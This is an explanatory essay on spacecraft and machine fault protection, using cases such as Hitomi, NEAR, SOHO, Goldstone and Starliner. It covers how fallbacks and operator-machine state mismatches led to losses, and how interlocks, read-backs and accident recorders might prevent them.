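While Hitomi drifted, its reaction wheels stored more and more momentum. Electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field normally slow the wheels down, but they work properly only if the software's estimate of the telescope's orientation is correct. At the last contact the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds of momentum, and the limit was 120. When the momentum passed that limit, the software classified this as a loss of wheel control and switched to thrusters.

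That conclusion also determined which safe mode Hitomi used. The spacecraft had a gentler safe mode that relied on its reaction wheels. JAXA found that if the angle to the Sun had triggered the response, the software would have entered that mode, switched to the spare computer and reset the false bias. Instead, a momentum alarm made the software move on to the thrusters almost at once.

The thruster mode switched to spare gyroscopes and used the Sun sensor, so it no longer depended on the false estimate. But operators had sent it wrong thruster settings four weeks earlier.

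On 28 February, the Hitomi telescope, already in orbit, extended a long bench that held some of its instruments. This changed its mass distribution, so a support company prepared new thruster settings. One software tool produced a table with six negative numbers, and the next tool needed them without the minus signs. The operator had used both tools but had never done this job, had no manual, and left the minus signs in. The operator then asked a colleague to run a simulation without explaining that the new settings needed checking, and nobody checked them. JAXA ordered the upload without noticing the error.

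With these settings, a request to push in the negative direction produced a push in the positive direction. If the telescope was turning in the positive direction, an attempt to slow it down sped it up.

At 21.7 degrees an hour, Hitomi would have taken almost 17 hours to make one full turn. JAXA calculated that the extended bench and the solar panels would break off at 90 to 150 degrees a second, or one full turn every 2.4 to 4 seconds. The original error reduced the telescope's power and observing time, but the fallback destroyed the telescope.

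### NEAR: a false alarm and an incomplete script

NEAR (Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous) ignited its main engine on 20 December 1998 for a 15-minute burn to catch up with the asteroid Eros. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) explains that the software was set to stop the engine if it measured a sideways acceleration above 0.10 metres per second squared, a sign of uncontrolled thrust. The normal jolt of ignition probably exceeded 0.15, and the burn ended within a fraction of a second. Engineers had recorded a similar jolt in July 1997, the only other time the engine had fired, but had not realised what it meant for the limit. The review board concluded that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during the jolt, the same remedy that would have saved Mars Polar Lander.

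Stopping was affordable here. NEAR would fly past Eros and could try again, which a spacecraft arriving at Mercury usually cannot. The more serious error was in the script of stored commands that ran after the abort:

1. During the burn, NEAR used its larger thrusters to control its orientation. The script should have handed this task back to the reaction wheels, but the command was missing.
2. NEAR had to turn 19 degrees to reach its safe orientation. The thrusters began the turn and set the craft rotating at about 1 degree a second.
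3. The script cut power to the thrusters 24 seconds after the abort. The wheels could not stop the rotation quickly enough, so NEAR swung past the Sun.
4. The software later fired thrusters to get rid of the excess momentum. When it finished, they stayed on for a few seconds, and because of the missing command the software used them to turn back towards the Sun. That added enough momentum to start the process again.

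When a firing period reached 300 seconds, fault protection switched to a spare control computer, which started with the normal settings and so made up for the missing command. NEAR recovered quickly after this switch in simulations, but in flight it kept firing. After five switches, the software stopped limiting the firing periods, as designed. Eight more firing periods followed over the next seven hours. The longest lasted over 1,000 seconds, and NEAR probably used most of the lost fuel during those hours.

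The board ran more than 128 simulations and could not fully explain what happened after the first 47 minutes. Simulations with very noisy gyroscopes gave the closest match, but in them the craft would not settle until the noise faded. The board had little evidence because a low-voltage shutdown had turned off the data recorders and erased the detailed telemetry.

Hoffman and colleagues credit fault protection with keeping NEAR's battery from running flat, but think it may have prolonged the recovery. In the lowest safe mode, the battery recharged at a twentieth of the rate at which it drained without sunlight, so nine minutes without sunlight took about three hours to make up. NEAR still ended in a stable orientation with a full battery, and controllers regained contact after 27 hours. They fired the engine again on 3 January 1999. The probe had enough fuel left for its mission but hardly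 any to spare.

### Lunar Trailblazer and Otter: losing power or contact

NASA's Lunar Trailblazer, built by Lockheed Martin to map water on the Moon, launched on 26 February 2025 and stopped communicating a day later. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) describes a review report that NASA released after a freedom-of-information request. The software meant to point the solar panels at the Sun pointed them 180 degrees away, and Lockheed Martin had not properly tested it before launch.

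An error of 180 degrees points the solar panels directly away from the Sun. Melito (2025), the board's chair, blames this error and "many erroneous on-board fault management actions" in *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report*. The board thought the team could have recovered from any one of the faults with enough time. Instead, according to Gizmodo's *The Stupidest Glitch Imaginable Killed a $72 Million Lunar Mission*, the craft went into a "cold state" with little power and no control of its orientation.

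Most safe modes first turn the solar panels towards the Sun. If the software has the direction backwards, repeating the turn with the same software will not help. The current from the panels provides separate evidence, so a fallback could check whether it rises after the turn and try the opposite direction if it stays near zero. This requires few resources, but it works only while the battery can still power the turn, and the software must allow for the craft being in the Earth's shadow.

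Otter, a small spacecraft from the company Starfish Space, launched on 1 October 2026 to inspect dead satellites. *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission* (Boyle, 2026) attributes the end of the $15 million NASA mission to a glitch in the fault protection. The Taiwanese news report *美國太空總署檢視退役衛星任務受挫 太空船失聯凸顯軌道挑戰* (林, 2026) gives the most specific account, describing an error that kept the radio off during the first checks in orbit, so that controllers could not restore two-way contact. *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) reports that Starfish, NASA and Astro Digital have concluded that Otter cannot be recovered.

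Switching off a radio briefly can make sense, to save power or restart a faulty unit, but it is dangerous if only a command from Earth can switch the radio on again. A timer that turned the receiver back on every few hours, regardless of the rest of the fault protection, would have given controllers repeated chances to regain contact. This would have worked only if the same error could not also block the timer.

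### BepiColombo and the record of safe mode

The European-Japanese spacecraft BepiColombo reached Mercury on 21 November 2026. Parsonson (2026), in *BepiColombo Enters Orbit Around Mercury Despite “Software Glitch”*, reports that it turned away from Earth as planned at 17:51 Central European Time and lost contact. Nobody could intervene during its burn, which began 93 minutes later and was due to last 37 minutes. When the signal returned, controllers found the spacecraft in safe mode.

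The burn had ended early, after achieving about 77% of the planned change in speed, based on the figure in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (Tangermann, 2026). If the thrust was steady, the engines stopped after about 28 minutes. ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) traces the problem to a software glitch but gives no details, so it is unclear whether the software misread a signal or failed in some other way.

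BepiColombo still entered orbit. Each orbit takes 75 hours instead of the planned 58, so by Kepler's third law its average distance from Mercury's centre is about 19% greater than planned. ESA adapted the remaining manoeuvres without adding any burns, and it still expects to separate the mission's two science orbiters on 9–10 December. The agency says it had designed the sequence to cope with unexpected events. BepiColombo also approached Mercury more slowly than spacecraft usually approach a planet, so it could probably tolerate a larger shortfall in its burn than the invented craft in the table could.

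Safe mode had also worked on BepiColombo in September. ESA's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success* describes how the craft entered safe mode after dropping its transfer module, corrected its orientation, reconfigured itself and reported back to Earth. In November the craft still had its two orbiters joined and no transfer module, so its safe mode had already run in that configuration.

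Spacecraft routinely recover through safe modes and other fallbacks. NASA's New Horizons went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to pass Pluto, and controllers had it ready in time for the flyby. Voyager 2 had a scheduled reset to fall back on in 2023, and NEAR's lowest safe mode eventually stabilised it. A successful recovery may get only a few lines in a mission update, while a safe mode that destroys a spacecraft leads to a review board and a long public report. Cases chosen because something went wrong therefore make fallbacks look much more dangerous than they are. Removing safe mode to avoid another loss like Hitomi's would cause far more losses than it prevented.

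### Testing a fallback before it is needed

A good fallback needs few inputs. NEAR's lowest safe mode mainly needed the direction of the Sun. The craft pointed its solar panels at the Sun and rotated around that line once every three hours, so that its antenna would sweep past Earth without the software having to calculate where Earth was. If each input independently has a 99% chance of being right, a fallback that needs ten inputs has about a 90% chance that all are right, while one that needs three has a 97% chance. A simple fallback can also do less, since a mode that only points at the Sun cannot complete an orbit insertion.

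The fallback's inputs also have to be independent of whatever caused the alarm. Engineers can list every sensor, estimate and stored setting it uses, then falsify them one at a time in a simulator. Testing Hitomi with a false orientation estimate would have exposed the missing Sun check. The test should cover the trigger as well as the response, because Hitomi's thruster mode used independent sensors but started hours too late. An independent sensor may be less precise than the main estimate, as Hitomi's Sun sensor was, so its limit has to be wider, but a check that reacts at 41 degrees is still good enough to keep a battery charged.

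Engineers should then test the fallback with the exact settings and scripts on board, and repeat the test whenever the mass, software or settings change. A simulation of Hitomi's new thruster settings should have shown that a command to slow the spin would speed it up. A full simulation of NEAR's aborted burn, continued for an hour after the engine stopped, should have revealed the missing command. From June to October 2026, ESA rehearsed BepiColombo's arrival and deliberately introduced problems into the simulations. But rehearsal has limits. NEAR's simulator could not reproduce most of what happened in flight.

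The last test is whether people can still intervene. The receiver has to stay on, or come back on by itself, in every state the fault protection can reach. The fallback should also delay irreversible actions until people have had a chance to respond. Hitomi's third contact ended at 10:04, the thrusters took over within a few minutes, and the telescope had probably broken up by about 10:45, before the next contact. A rule that shut off the thrusters if the spin increased when they were supposed to be slowing it could have kept the telescope intact until that contact.

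A limit on fuel use would serve the same purpose. NEAR burned 29 kilograms of fuel while firing its thrusters for about 7,900 seconds, so a cap of 1,500 seconds would have limited the loss to roughly 5.5 kilograms at the average rate. But a craft that stops firing while it is still tumbling may drain its battery before anyone can contact it. The designer has to work out whether the fuel or the battery would run out first. NEAR's battery could have reached the low-voltage limit in as little as nine minutes without sunlight.

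## Keeping operators and machine agreed on the machine's state

Operators who can still reach a machine can help it only if they know what state it is in. On 16 September 2025, staff at NASA's Goldstone complex in California found water in the base of their largest antenna. As a precaution, they ordered it to "stow", or move the dish to its parking position. The antenna had already turned too far, and the command turned it further in the same direction, causing more damage.

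The same command is usually harmless. It was disastrous this time because of how the antenna's cables were wound, which nobody can tell from the direction of the dish.

### Two ways to face west

The 70-metre Goldstone dish turns on a fixed concrete base, so cables and hoses have to run from a fixed part to a moving one. JPL's description of the original 64-metre dish calls this bundle the cable wrap-up. It had room for 60 large lines carrying water, coolant, electrical power and signals. The bundle twists as the antenna turns one way and untwists as it turns back.

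According to *Antenna Positioning* (Slobin, 2010), the 70-metre dish can turn 265 degrees either way from a neutral position, which at Goldstone faces north-east. That range totals 530 degrees, 170 more than a full turn, so the dish can reach some directions by turning either way from neutral. For example, it can face due west by turning 225 degrees clockwise or 135 degrees anticlockwise. The dish looks the same from outside in both cases, but the twist in its cables differs by a full turn.

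Suppose an operator now tells the dish to turn another 60 degrees clockwise:

| | Dish came round clockwise | Dish came round anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Twist in the cables before the command | 225° clockwise | 135° anticlockwise |
| Twist afterwards | 285° clockwise | 75° anticlockwise |
| Result | 20° past the limit | Cables looser than before |

The overlap is there because an antenna that reaches the end of its cables has to go back the long way round, and it can't observe while it does so. A full unwinding takes nine minutes at the Very Large Array in New Mexico, according to NRAO's user guide *Antenna Wraps*. The 70-metre dish turns at a quarter of a degree per second, so it would need 24 minutes.

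The overlap adds a piece of state. A sensor that measures only direction gives the same reading for both windings, so the control system has to keep track of the turns in some other way, and that record can be wrong.

### Goldstone: a wrong record and a disabled limit

NASA (2026) describes the mishap as a combination of weak software, human error and a broken safeguard that nobody knew about. In outline:

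1. On 15 September an electrical problem made the control system misreport the antenna's rotation state. Nobody noticed.
2. The next day the antenna was following Juno, a spacecraft at Jupiter, and kept running into limit stops because of the false state.
3. While the operators looked for the cause of the stops, some of their troubleshooting steps bypassed safeguards in the software and the hardware. They did not intend this.
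4. The antenna turned past its limits. The last mechanical safeguard, a hydraulic limit system, should have stopped it but did not work, because an earlier incident that nobody documented had damaged it.
5. Water lines broke and flooded the base. The operators then sent the stow command.

The limit stops were the best clue. Repeated stops mean either that the cables are near the end of their travel or that the control system has the wrong position, and either way someone should inspect the cables before the antenna moves again. The staff seem to have treated the stops mainly as an obstacle to the tracking session. We Report Space's *NASA's Most Powerful Antenna Is Offline After a Preventable Accident* says that operators recovered the antenna by hand each time without understanding why the limits kept triggering. It is an AI-assisted article on the investigation report, so it is a weaker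 source.

A stow command could turn the dish the wrong way if the control system's record of the cable twist were off by a full turn. Suppose the cables have 280 degrees of clockwise twist, 15 past the limit, but the record shows 80 degrees anticlockwise. Both values fit the direction of the dish. If the parking position is at neutral (an assumption, like the numbers here), the control system will turn the dish 80 degrees clockwise to remove the recorded twist, which increases the real twist to 360 degrees. It should have turned the dish 280 degrees anticlockwise.

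Outsiders can't check whether this is what happened. Foust (2026), in *Deep Space Network antenna mishap blamed on poor training and procedures*, reports that the version of the investigation report NASA released in June 2026 blacks out nearly all the details of the six critical events it identified. NASA says the redactions protect proprietary and private information. They also keep other antenna operators from learning which safeguards the staff bypassed and how.

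More than 750,000 litres of water, some of it mixed with glycol, flooded the base. NASA estimates the repairs will cost $4.1–4.6 million. The antenna will stay offline until about October 2028, but most of that time is for an upgrade that was already due to start in August 2026, so the mishap itself accounts for about eleven months of lost use.

The investigators also blamed pressure to keep the antenna running. Staff worked long hours, took on tasks outside their qualifications and skipped tests that would have caused delay. Foust quotes the investigators' term for this behavior, "personal heroics". The investigators concluded that more willingness to "leave the antenna in a failed state" would probably have prevented the outcome.

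### SOHO: switching off the gyroscope that was right

SOHO, a European-American spacecraft that watches the Sun from about 1.5 million kilometres away, nearly became a total loss in June 1998 for a similar reason. NASA/ESA (1998) found nothing wrong on board. The spacecraft followed its commands, but the ground controllers were wrong about its state.

SOHO had three gyroscopes that measured its roll, the rotation around the line to the Sun. Gyro A controlled the roll in safe mode, Gyro B raised the alarm if the craft rolled too fast, and Gyro C served the main computer. To reduce wear, the team had changed a command script so that it stopped Gyro A after a calibration. The new version should have included a command that let the spacecraft restart Gyro A whenever it entered safe mode, but the person who changed the script left it out. The script kept its old name, so a reviewer who read only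 the script names would not have learned that it now stopped a gyroscope.

| US Eastern time, 24–25 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:16 | Gyro B, left on a setting that makes rotation look 20 times too fast, triggers safe mode |
| 21:52 | The team has put Gyro B's setting right |
| 22:20 | The computer starts to control the roll with Gyro A, which is not spinning |
| 22:34 | Thrusters start to spin the spacecraft up |
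| 22:35 | Gyro B detects the rotation and triggers safe mode again |
| Soon after | The team decides that Gyro B is faulty and turns it off |
| 00:38 | SOHO enters safe mode for the third time |
| 00:43 | Telemetry stops |

Like Hitomi's software, SOHO's subtracted a bias from each gyroscope reading. A stopped gyroscope reads zero, so after the subtraction the software calculated a rotation that didn't exist. The stored bias for Gyro A was about 0.6 degrees an hour, which produced a false error of about 0.15 degrees after 15 minutes, and the thrusters fired to correct it. Because Gyro A still read zero, the software didn't register that the craft was now turning, and the thrusters kept firing. Gyro B detected the real rotation within a minute.

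Gyro A now showed no rotation, while Gyro B showed a changing rotation. The team believed Gyro A, but its zero reading could mean either that the spacecraft was not rolling or that the gyroscope itself was not spinning. Gyro B had also caused a false alarm three hours earlier, which may have made it easier to blame, even though the team had found and corrected the cause.

Other telemetry could have shown the team that Gyro A was not spinning. The thrusters were firing and the Sun sensor's readings were varying, but Gyro A's output did not change. SOHO had also saved its last three sets of telemetry from before each safe mode. The operating script required the team to examine them and confirm that Gyro A was spinning before going further, but the team did neither. The old control room could not display the saved data in a convenient form, a defect that someone had reported in 1994. The new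 control room could, but the team had moved back to the old one after the first safe mode. According to the board, the team had more than five hours in which checking Gyro A would have prevented the loss.

With Gyro B off, SOHO could not detect a fast roll. It spun until it lost control of its orientation, then lost power and contact with Earth. NASA Safety Center's *The Million-Mile Rescue* describes the recovery. Radar found the spacecraft on 23 July, and controllers made contact on 3 August, after its orbit around the Sun had brought some light back onto its panels. It was fully working again on 25 September, and all twelve instruments had survived temperatures between −120 and 100 °C.

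### Starliner: the right actions for another time

A machine can lose track of its own state even when its operators don't cause the error. Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first orbital test flight, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. It timed its flight by a clock that counted the time since launch. The capsule copied that time from its Atlas V rocket too early in the countdown, so the clock was wrong by 11 hours.

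When Starliner separated from the rocket about 15 minutes after launch, its software acted as if the flight were in a different phase. It did not start the burn that should have put the capsule into a stable orbit, and it repeatedly fired the small thrusters to hold a precise orientation the capsule did not yet need. Controllers noticed the missing burn, but radio link problems delayed their commands. By the time they had the capsule in a safe orbit, it had used too much fuel to reach the International Space Station, and it landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

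A clock could have revealed that Schiaparelli had not landed, but Starliner needed to check its clock against a physical event. The capsule can directly sense its separation from the rocket, which happens about 15 minutes into the flight, so a clock showing a very different time at that moment must be wrong. Boeing had also ended its joint simulation with the rocket's maker at separation. Its programme manager, John Mulholland, later said that continuing the simulation to the first burn would have revealed the error.

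### Soyuz TM-5: a crew that stopped the sequence

After the Starliner flight, NASA said that astronauts on board could have taken over. The crew of the Soviet spacecraft Soyuz TM-5 had to do so in September 1988, with far less margin. Vladimir Lyakhov and Abdul Ahad Mohmand left the Mir station, discarded the orbital module, which held the toilet, most of the living space and the docking equipment, and prepared to fire the engine to leave orbit.

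The engine did not fire on time because an infrared horizon sensor could not confirm the craft's orientation. Light at the boundary between day and night had apparently interfered with the sensor. About seven minutes later the sensor recovered, and the computer started the engine because it had checked the craft's orientation but not whether it was still the right time to fire. Lyakhov shut the engine off after a few seconds. A spacecraft in low orbit covers more than 3,000 kilometres in seven minutes, so the crew would otherwise have come down that far from the landing site.

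A second attempt about three hours later also failed. The computer, reportedly using a program stored for the craft's June docking with Mir, cut the burn short. Lyakhov restarted the engine by hand, but the computer stopped it again after about a minute, well short of a full burn.

Some time later, the computer started the sequence that follows a completed burn, in which the crew's capsule separates from the module that carries the engine. The crew noticed and stopped it. Without the engine, they would have had no way down. The main events are well established, but accounts differ on whether Lyakhov or Mohmand noticed first and on how close the separation was. Some put it less than a minute away. The two men spent another day in the cramped capsule and landed safely on 7 September. Later crews kept the orbital module until after the burn.

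### Mode confusion

Human-factors researchers call it mode confusion when a person believes a machine is in one mode while it is in another. The standard example is an Airbus A320 that flew into a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. French investigators could not prove the cause, but a leading explanation is that the pilots entered "33" for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that read it as 3,300 feet a minute. That is nearly 17 metres a second, compared with about 4 for a 3.3-degree descent at a normal approach speed.

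The cases in this section are related but wider, because the hidden state was not always a mode. It could be a winding, a stopped gyroscope or a clock. It helps to separate what was so, what the software worked from and what people believed:

| | What was so | What the software worked from | What people believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstone | Cables past their limit | A false rotation state | That it was safe to stow |
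| SOHO | Gyro A stopped, Gyro B right | Gyro A's zero | Gyro A right, Gyro B faulty |
| Starliner | Just off the rocket | A clock 11 hours out | That the burn would start on time |
| Soyuz TM-5 | Still in orbit, burn incomplete | A sequence for a finished burn | That they still needed the engine |

The remedy depends on where the mismatch is. SOHO's operators had access to the right information and needed to see it. At Goldstone, the control system's own record was wrong, so a clearer display would only have shown the error more clearly. Soyuz was the only case in which the people were right and the software was wrong, and they also had a way to stop the software.

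### Showing the evidence behind a reported state

For any state that could lead to serious damage if it were wrong, operators should be able to see the measurement behind it, when it was made, and at least one other measurement that ought to agree. For example, a display that shows "Gyro A: 0" should also show when the gyro's wheel is not spinning, because that is a reason to doubt the zero.

As a modest example, LSST's *Azimuth Cable Wrap Screen*, from the software manual for a survey telescope in Chile, describes a screen that gives separate positions for the cable wrap's two motors and for the telescope, and plots the telescope's position against its limits. An operator could see if the wrap and the telescope stopped moving together. At Goldstone, the second measurement would have to come from the cables themselves, for instance from a camera pointed at the bundle or a painted pointer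 that turns with it, neither of which depends on the control system's count of turns.

A mechanical part can also record a machine's state. NSO's *Enclosure Azimuth End Stops* describes a design for a solar telescope's rotating enclosure, which can turn 200 degrees either way from its centre and so can reach some headings from either direction. At those headings, a lever with two stable positions blocks rotation in one direction and allows it in the other. The lever's position records which way the enclosure came round, and a power failure would not change it.

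Showing operators more measurements gives them more to read, and an operator with 200 raw values on the screen may miss the one that matters. Designers can limit this risk by showing the extra measurements only when they conflict. That would have been enough for SOHO, where one gyroscope stayed at zero while the thrusters fired.

The more drastic option is to remove the hidden state by limiting the antenna to 360 degrees of rotation, so that each direction has only one cable winding. Masson (1996), in *Azimuth Cable Wrap*, found that with this limit the Submillimeter Array, a group of radio telescopes in Hawaii, would spend up to 4% of a worst-case observation on long detours. Those dishes turn at 4 degrees a second, so half a turn takes 45 seconds. The Goldstone dish would need 12 minutes, so it could lose much more time under a similar limit.

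### Reading back the effect of a command

In radio procedure, the person who receives an order repeats it so that the sender can catch a mishearing. Software can do the same, but repetition would not have helped at Goldstone, because the control system received the same command the operators sent, "stow".

To be useful, a read-back has to state the command's expected effect. In the invented stow example, it would be "turn 80 degrees clockwise, taking 5 minutes 20 seconds". Someone who knew that the antenna had been turning clockwise when it passed its limit could object that it should go back the other way. Without that knowledge, they would probably confirm it, since the prediction comes from the same false record as the command. So a read-back works only when the person checking it has an independent idea of what should happen.

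A small trial move does not depend on that. Turning the dish 2 degrees takes about eight seconds, and a colleague watching the cables can see whether they tighten or loosen. For SOHO, the equivalent was to fire the thrusters briefly and see whether Gyro A's reading changed. Similarly, the board recommended that operators check the configuration before any critical activity and verify the spacecraft's response to each critical command.

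Checks take longer when the spacecraft is farther away. A signal takes about 5 seconds to reach SOHO, so a check takes its operators very little time, but at Mars each check can take more than 40 minutes. At any distance, reading back 100 commands at half a minute each adds 50 minutes of work, and operators may start confirming without reading, like warehouse staff who get too many questions from a robot. Effect read-back is best kept for commands that move something heavy, change which sensor is in control or switch off a safeguard.

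### Refusing a command when its conditions fail

Interlocks are another remedy, and the conditions for these cases are short:

- **Goldstone:** do not stow unless two independent measurements of the twist agree and both are within the limit.
- **SOHO:** do not give a gyroscope control of the roll until a measurement of its wheel speed shows that it is spinning.
- **Starliner:** at separation from the rocket, do not use the clock unless it shows roughly 15 minutes.
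- **Soyuz:** do not start the burn outside its time window, and do not drop the engine until an accelerometer shows that the burn has slowed the craft enough.

The last one needs a measurement because a stored "burn complete" flag could be as wrong as the rest of the program. Mars Global Surveyor showed how far the effects of one bad stored value can spread. A refusal also needs to include its reason, as in "stow refused: twist sensors differ by 360 degrees", so that people know what to check. If they see only "stow refused", they may just try again.

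Refusal is the fastest of these remedies in normal use, since it adds no delay when the conditions hold, but it can be dangerous in an emergency. If a storm is approaching, a large dish may need to stow at once, and a dish that refuses to move because its twist sensor has failed would be left exposed to the wind. Starliner could not simply stop either, because it needed the burn to reach a stable orbit. It would have had to reject its clock and count from separation instead. Designers therefore give operators an override for many refusals, and the override becomes the weakest part of the safeguard.

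### Making bypassed and broken safeguards visible

Engineers need to bypass safeguards to repair things. Lick Observatory's *End of Travel for the Azimuth* explains how to recover a telescope that has gone past its cable limit and tripped a circuit breaker. Staff press an override key, reset the breaker and move the telescope away from the limit very carefully, and the instructions call for two people. The danger at Goldstone was that the operators did not know they had bypassed a safeguard.

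*MTRotator CCW Limit Switches and Pull Cord Alarms*, a page of LSST instructions for clearing a camera rotator fault, describes two ways to keep track of disabled protections. One alarm turns purple while an override is in force and goes back to red when staff release it, so anyone looking at the screen can see when the protection is off. For another bypass, the instructions tell staff to remember to remove it, which is a weaker method because after a long night people are likely to miss a step that depends on memory.

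A better rule is to show every bypass on the main control screen, with its start time and the name of the person who set it, and to end it automatically unless someone renews it. Renewals slow repairs. In a six-hour job, a bypass that lapses every half hour needs renewing 11 times, and some staff will find a way to keep the renewal key held down. A one-hour limit might be a better compromise for routine work, with a shorter limit whenever the machine is moving under power.

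A safeguard can fail without any sign on the operators' screens, so only a test will reveal the failure. According to We Report Space, the investigators found no evidence of a functional test of Goldstone's hydraulic limit in more than 20 years. If a system like that has a 10% chance of failing unnoticed in any year, the chance that it still works after 20 years without a test or repair is about 12%. Testing it requires taking the antenna out of service and deliberately driving it towards its limit, which would cause the kind of delay the staff were trying to avoid.

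The remaining drawback is the time spent waiting. SOHO's designers built its safe mode to protect the craft for at least 48 hours, so that people could work out what had gone wrong. The team began the first recovery after about two hours because they had a full week of manoeuvres planned, with no spare time. The craft was then lost, and recovering it took 92 days. Measured in days lost, waiting the full two days after every safe mode would have been worthwhile even if only one rushed recovery in 46 ended this badly.

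## Investigating a misreading and applying the lesson elsewhere

SOHO's investigators had telemetry, command scripts and a team to interview, and traced the loss of contact to one command missing from a script. An investigation has to go further than that to help other projects. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), investigators in fields such as aviation ask what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. The answers usually become less certain in that order.

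### From a timeline to a recommendation

NASA's inquiry into DART, which hit the satellite it was meant to approach, followed the usual steps. Both craft stayed in orbit, so nobody could examine them, and the board worked from telemetry, hardware tests and simulations. According to NASA, it did the following:

1. It built two timelines, one leading to the collision and one to DART's early retirement.
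2. It identified the proximate causes, the immediate ones without which the mishap would not have happened. DART retired early because it had used too much fuel.
3. It asked why until it reached root causes, which other projects might share. The high fuel use led back to the filter's gain, which engineers had lowered after correcting a missing unit conversion in a simulation. The launch was close, and the board named schedule pressure as the root cause of their failure to test the new value properly.
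4. It checked the explanation by changing one thing. With the original gain, the resets would have stopped.
5. It made recommendations, such as management checks against launching a spacecraft that nobody has fully tested.

Step 4 works well for software, because investigators can rerun the same code with a different setting. They can't rerun a project with a later launch date to see whether the engineers would have tested the gain, so findings about organisations depend more on judgement.

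The root cause that a board reports also depends on when it stops asking why. The Mars Climate Orbiter board gave the wrong unit in a file as the root cause. Under the DART board's definition, that error would be a proximate cause, and the root causes would be the reasons nobody caught it.

### The DART board's findings about the organisation

DART began in 2001 as a cheap, high-risk experiment with a proposed cost of $47 million. By launch it had cost $110 million and become a prominent part of NASA's plans for the Moon and Mars. NASA was now much less willing to see it fail, but the design still could not tolerate a single fault.

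The board found that the design team lacked training and experience, and rejected expert advice because it thought following it would be risky. This led to inadequate design and testing of the navigation system. The team's worry had some basis, since late changes do cause errors, as DART's own change of gain did. The board recommended that teams formally document how they handle reviewers' findings, which leaves the decision with the team but lets someone else check the reasons.

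Earlier NASA projects had already recorded lessons about many of DART's weaknesses. The board wanted an independent check of how each project uses such lessons. It also criticised the team's failure analysis for covering navigation parts that stopped working completely but not parts that worked badly. The receiver that misled DART was still working, but with a small constant error.

NASA headquarters disagreed with one of the board's findings, which concerned the type of contract. NASA had bought only the data from the flight, set broad requirements and left most design decisions to the contractor, Orbital Sciences. For complex, high-priority missions, the board wanted NASA to use such contracts only for the initial concept and then switch to detailed government specifications. Headquarters replied that these contracts could still work with proper peer review and "appropriate management rigor".

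One failed mission can't settle that dispute. NASA's safety office observed that the project had not followed existing agency requirements, much as NASA had concluded about Mars Climate Orbiter in 2000. If so, more detailed specifications would have helped only if someone had enforced them.

### Missing data and withheld reports

NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) calls the lack of telemetry from Mars Polar Lander's descent a major mistake. The software error would have stopped the lander's engines in the final phase of the descent, but the report concludes that there is "no way to know" whether the lander reached that phase.

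People often leave out that uncertainty when they retell the case. NASA's public list of incidents presents the early engine shutdown as fact. The same list, last updated in 2021, still attributes the loss of Mars Global Surveyor to an unknown solar panel failure, although in 2007 NASA had traced the probable cause to a misdirected memory upload. An engineer who relied on the list would try to improve the solar panels instead of the checks on uploads.

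In other cases the evidence exists but outsiders can't see it, at least for a time. NASA withheld the full DART report under export-control rules and published a ten-page overview. (The board had found that perceived export restrictions also kept the project from communicating enough with a foreign supplier.) The Goldstone report was redacted, NASA released the Lunar Trailblazer report only on request, and Cruise disclosed the dragging late.

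A summary can still be useful if it explains how the failure happened. DART's overview describes the receiver's error, the reset rule and the effect of the gain, which is enough for another team to check its own filter.

### Recorders for robots

Winfield and colleagues propose that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would store timestamped records of sensor data, the software's high-level decisions, the commands sent to the motors and the positions the joints actually reached. For spoken commands, it would ideally keep both the audio and the speech software's transcript.

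Keeping both would help an investigator find where a misreading occurred. Suppose someone says "Don't move the pan" and the robot moves it:

| Recognised text | Recorded decision | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|
| "Move the pan" | Move it | Speech recognition |
| "Don't move the pan" | Move it | Interpretation of the command |
| "Don't move the pan" | Leave it | Motor control |

If a language model makes the decision, the recorder should also store the model's exact input, version and settings so that investigators can rerun the decision. They may need many runs, because a model's output is often partly random. The model's own explanation is worth keeping, but it is another output and might not describe how the model reached its decision.

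The researchers work through an invented accident in which an elderly woman falls and her robot doesn't call for help. In the robot's log, investigators find that it had repeatedly lost its connection to the home's hub and had asked her aloud to help fix it. They draw a graph of causes and test each link by asking whether the effect would have happened without the cause. They conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall, and that it failed to raise the alarm largely because its connection to the hub was down. Her alarm bracelet, which she had forgotten to put on, used the same connection. They recommend adding a backup connection and sending a fault message to an engineer instead of to her. The case illustrates the method but can't test it, so the researchers planned to stage mock accidents with real robots and volunteers.

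That investigation used 24 hours of data. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours, but some car recorders keep only 30 seconds, which would have lost most of the evidence. Storing a day of sound and pictures from someone's home is a serious intrusion, however, so a designer has to decide how much to keep and who may access it.

Cars are ahead of other robots in keeping such records. The detailed timelines of the Tempe and San Francisco crashes exist because the cars logged how their software labelled objects and the paths it predicted for them. The European Union has required event recorders in all new cars since July 2024, but these store a few seconds of data such as speed and braking, not what any driving software perceived. For other machines, an EU regulation adopted in 2023 and written to apply from January 2027 requires those with "self-evolving" behaviour to record data about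 safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The data is meant to let authorities check compliance, which is a narrower purpose than explaining accidents.

In 2020 Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent of an air accident agency to investigate accidents involving robots in homes and public places, so an owner would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill. A later book version of *Robot Accident Investigation* adds that engineers should design robot software with investigations in mind.

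### Leveson's argument about software and specifications

A perfect recording would show what the software did, but not why people designed it that way. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares five losses and argues that the software mostly did what its specification required, and that the flaws were in the requirements and the organisations that produced them. Software doesn't wear out the way a valve does, so every software error is a design error, and a spare computer running the same program will repeat it.

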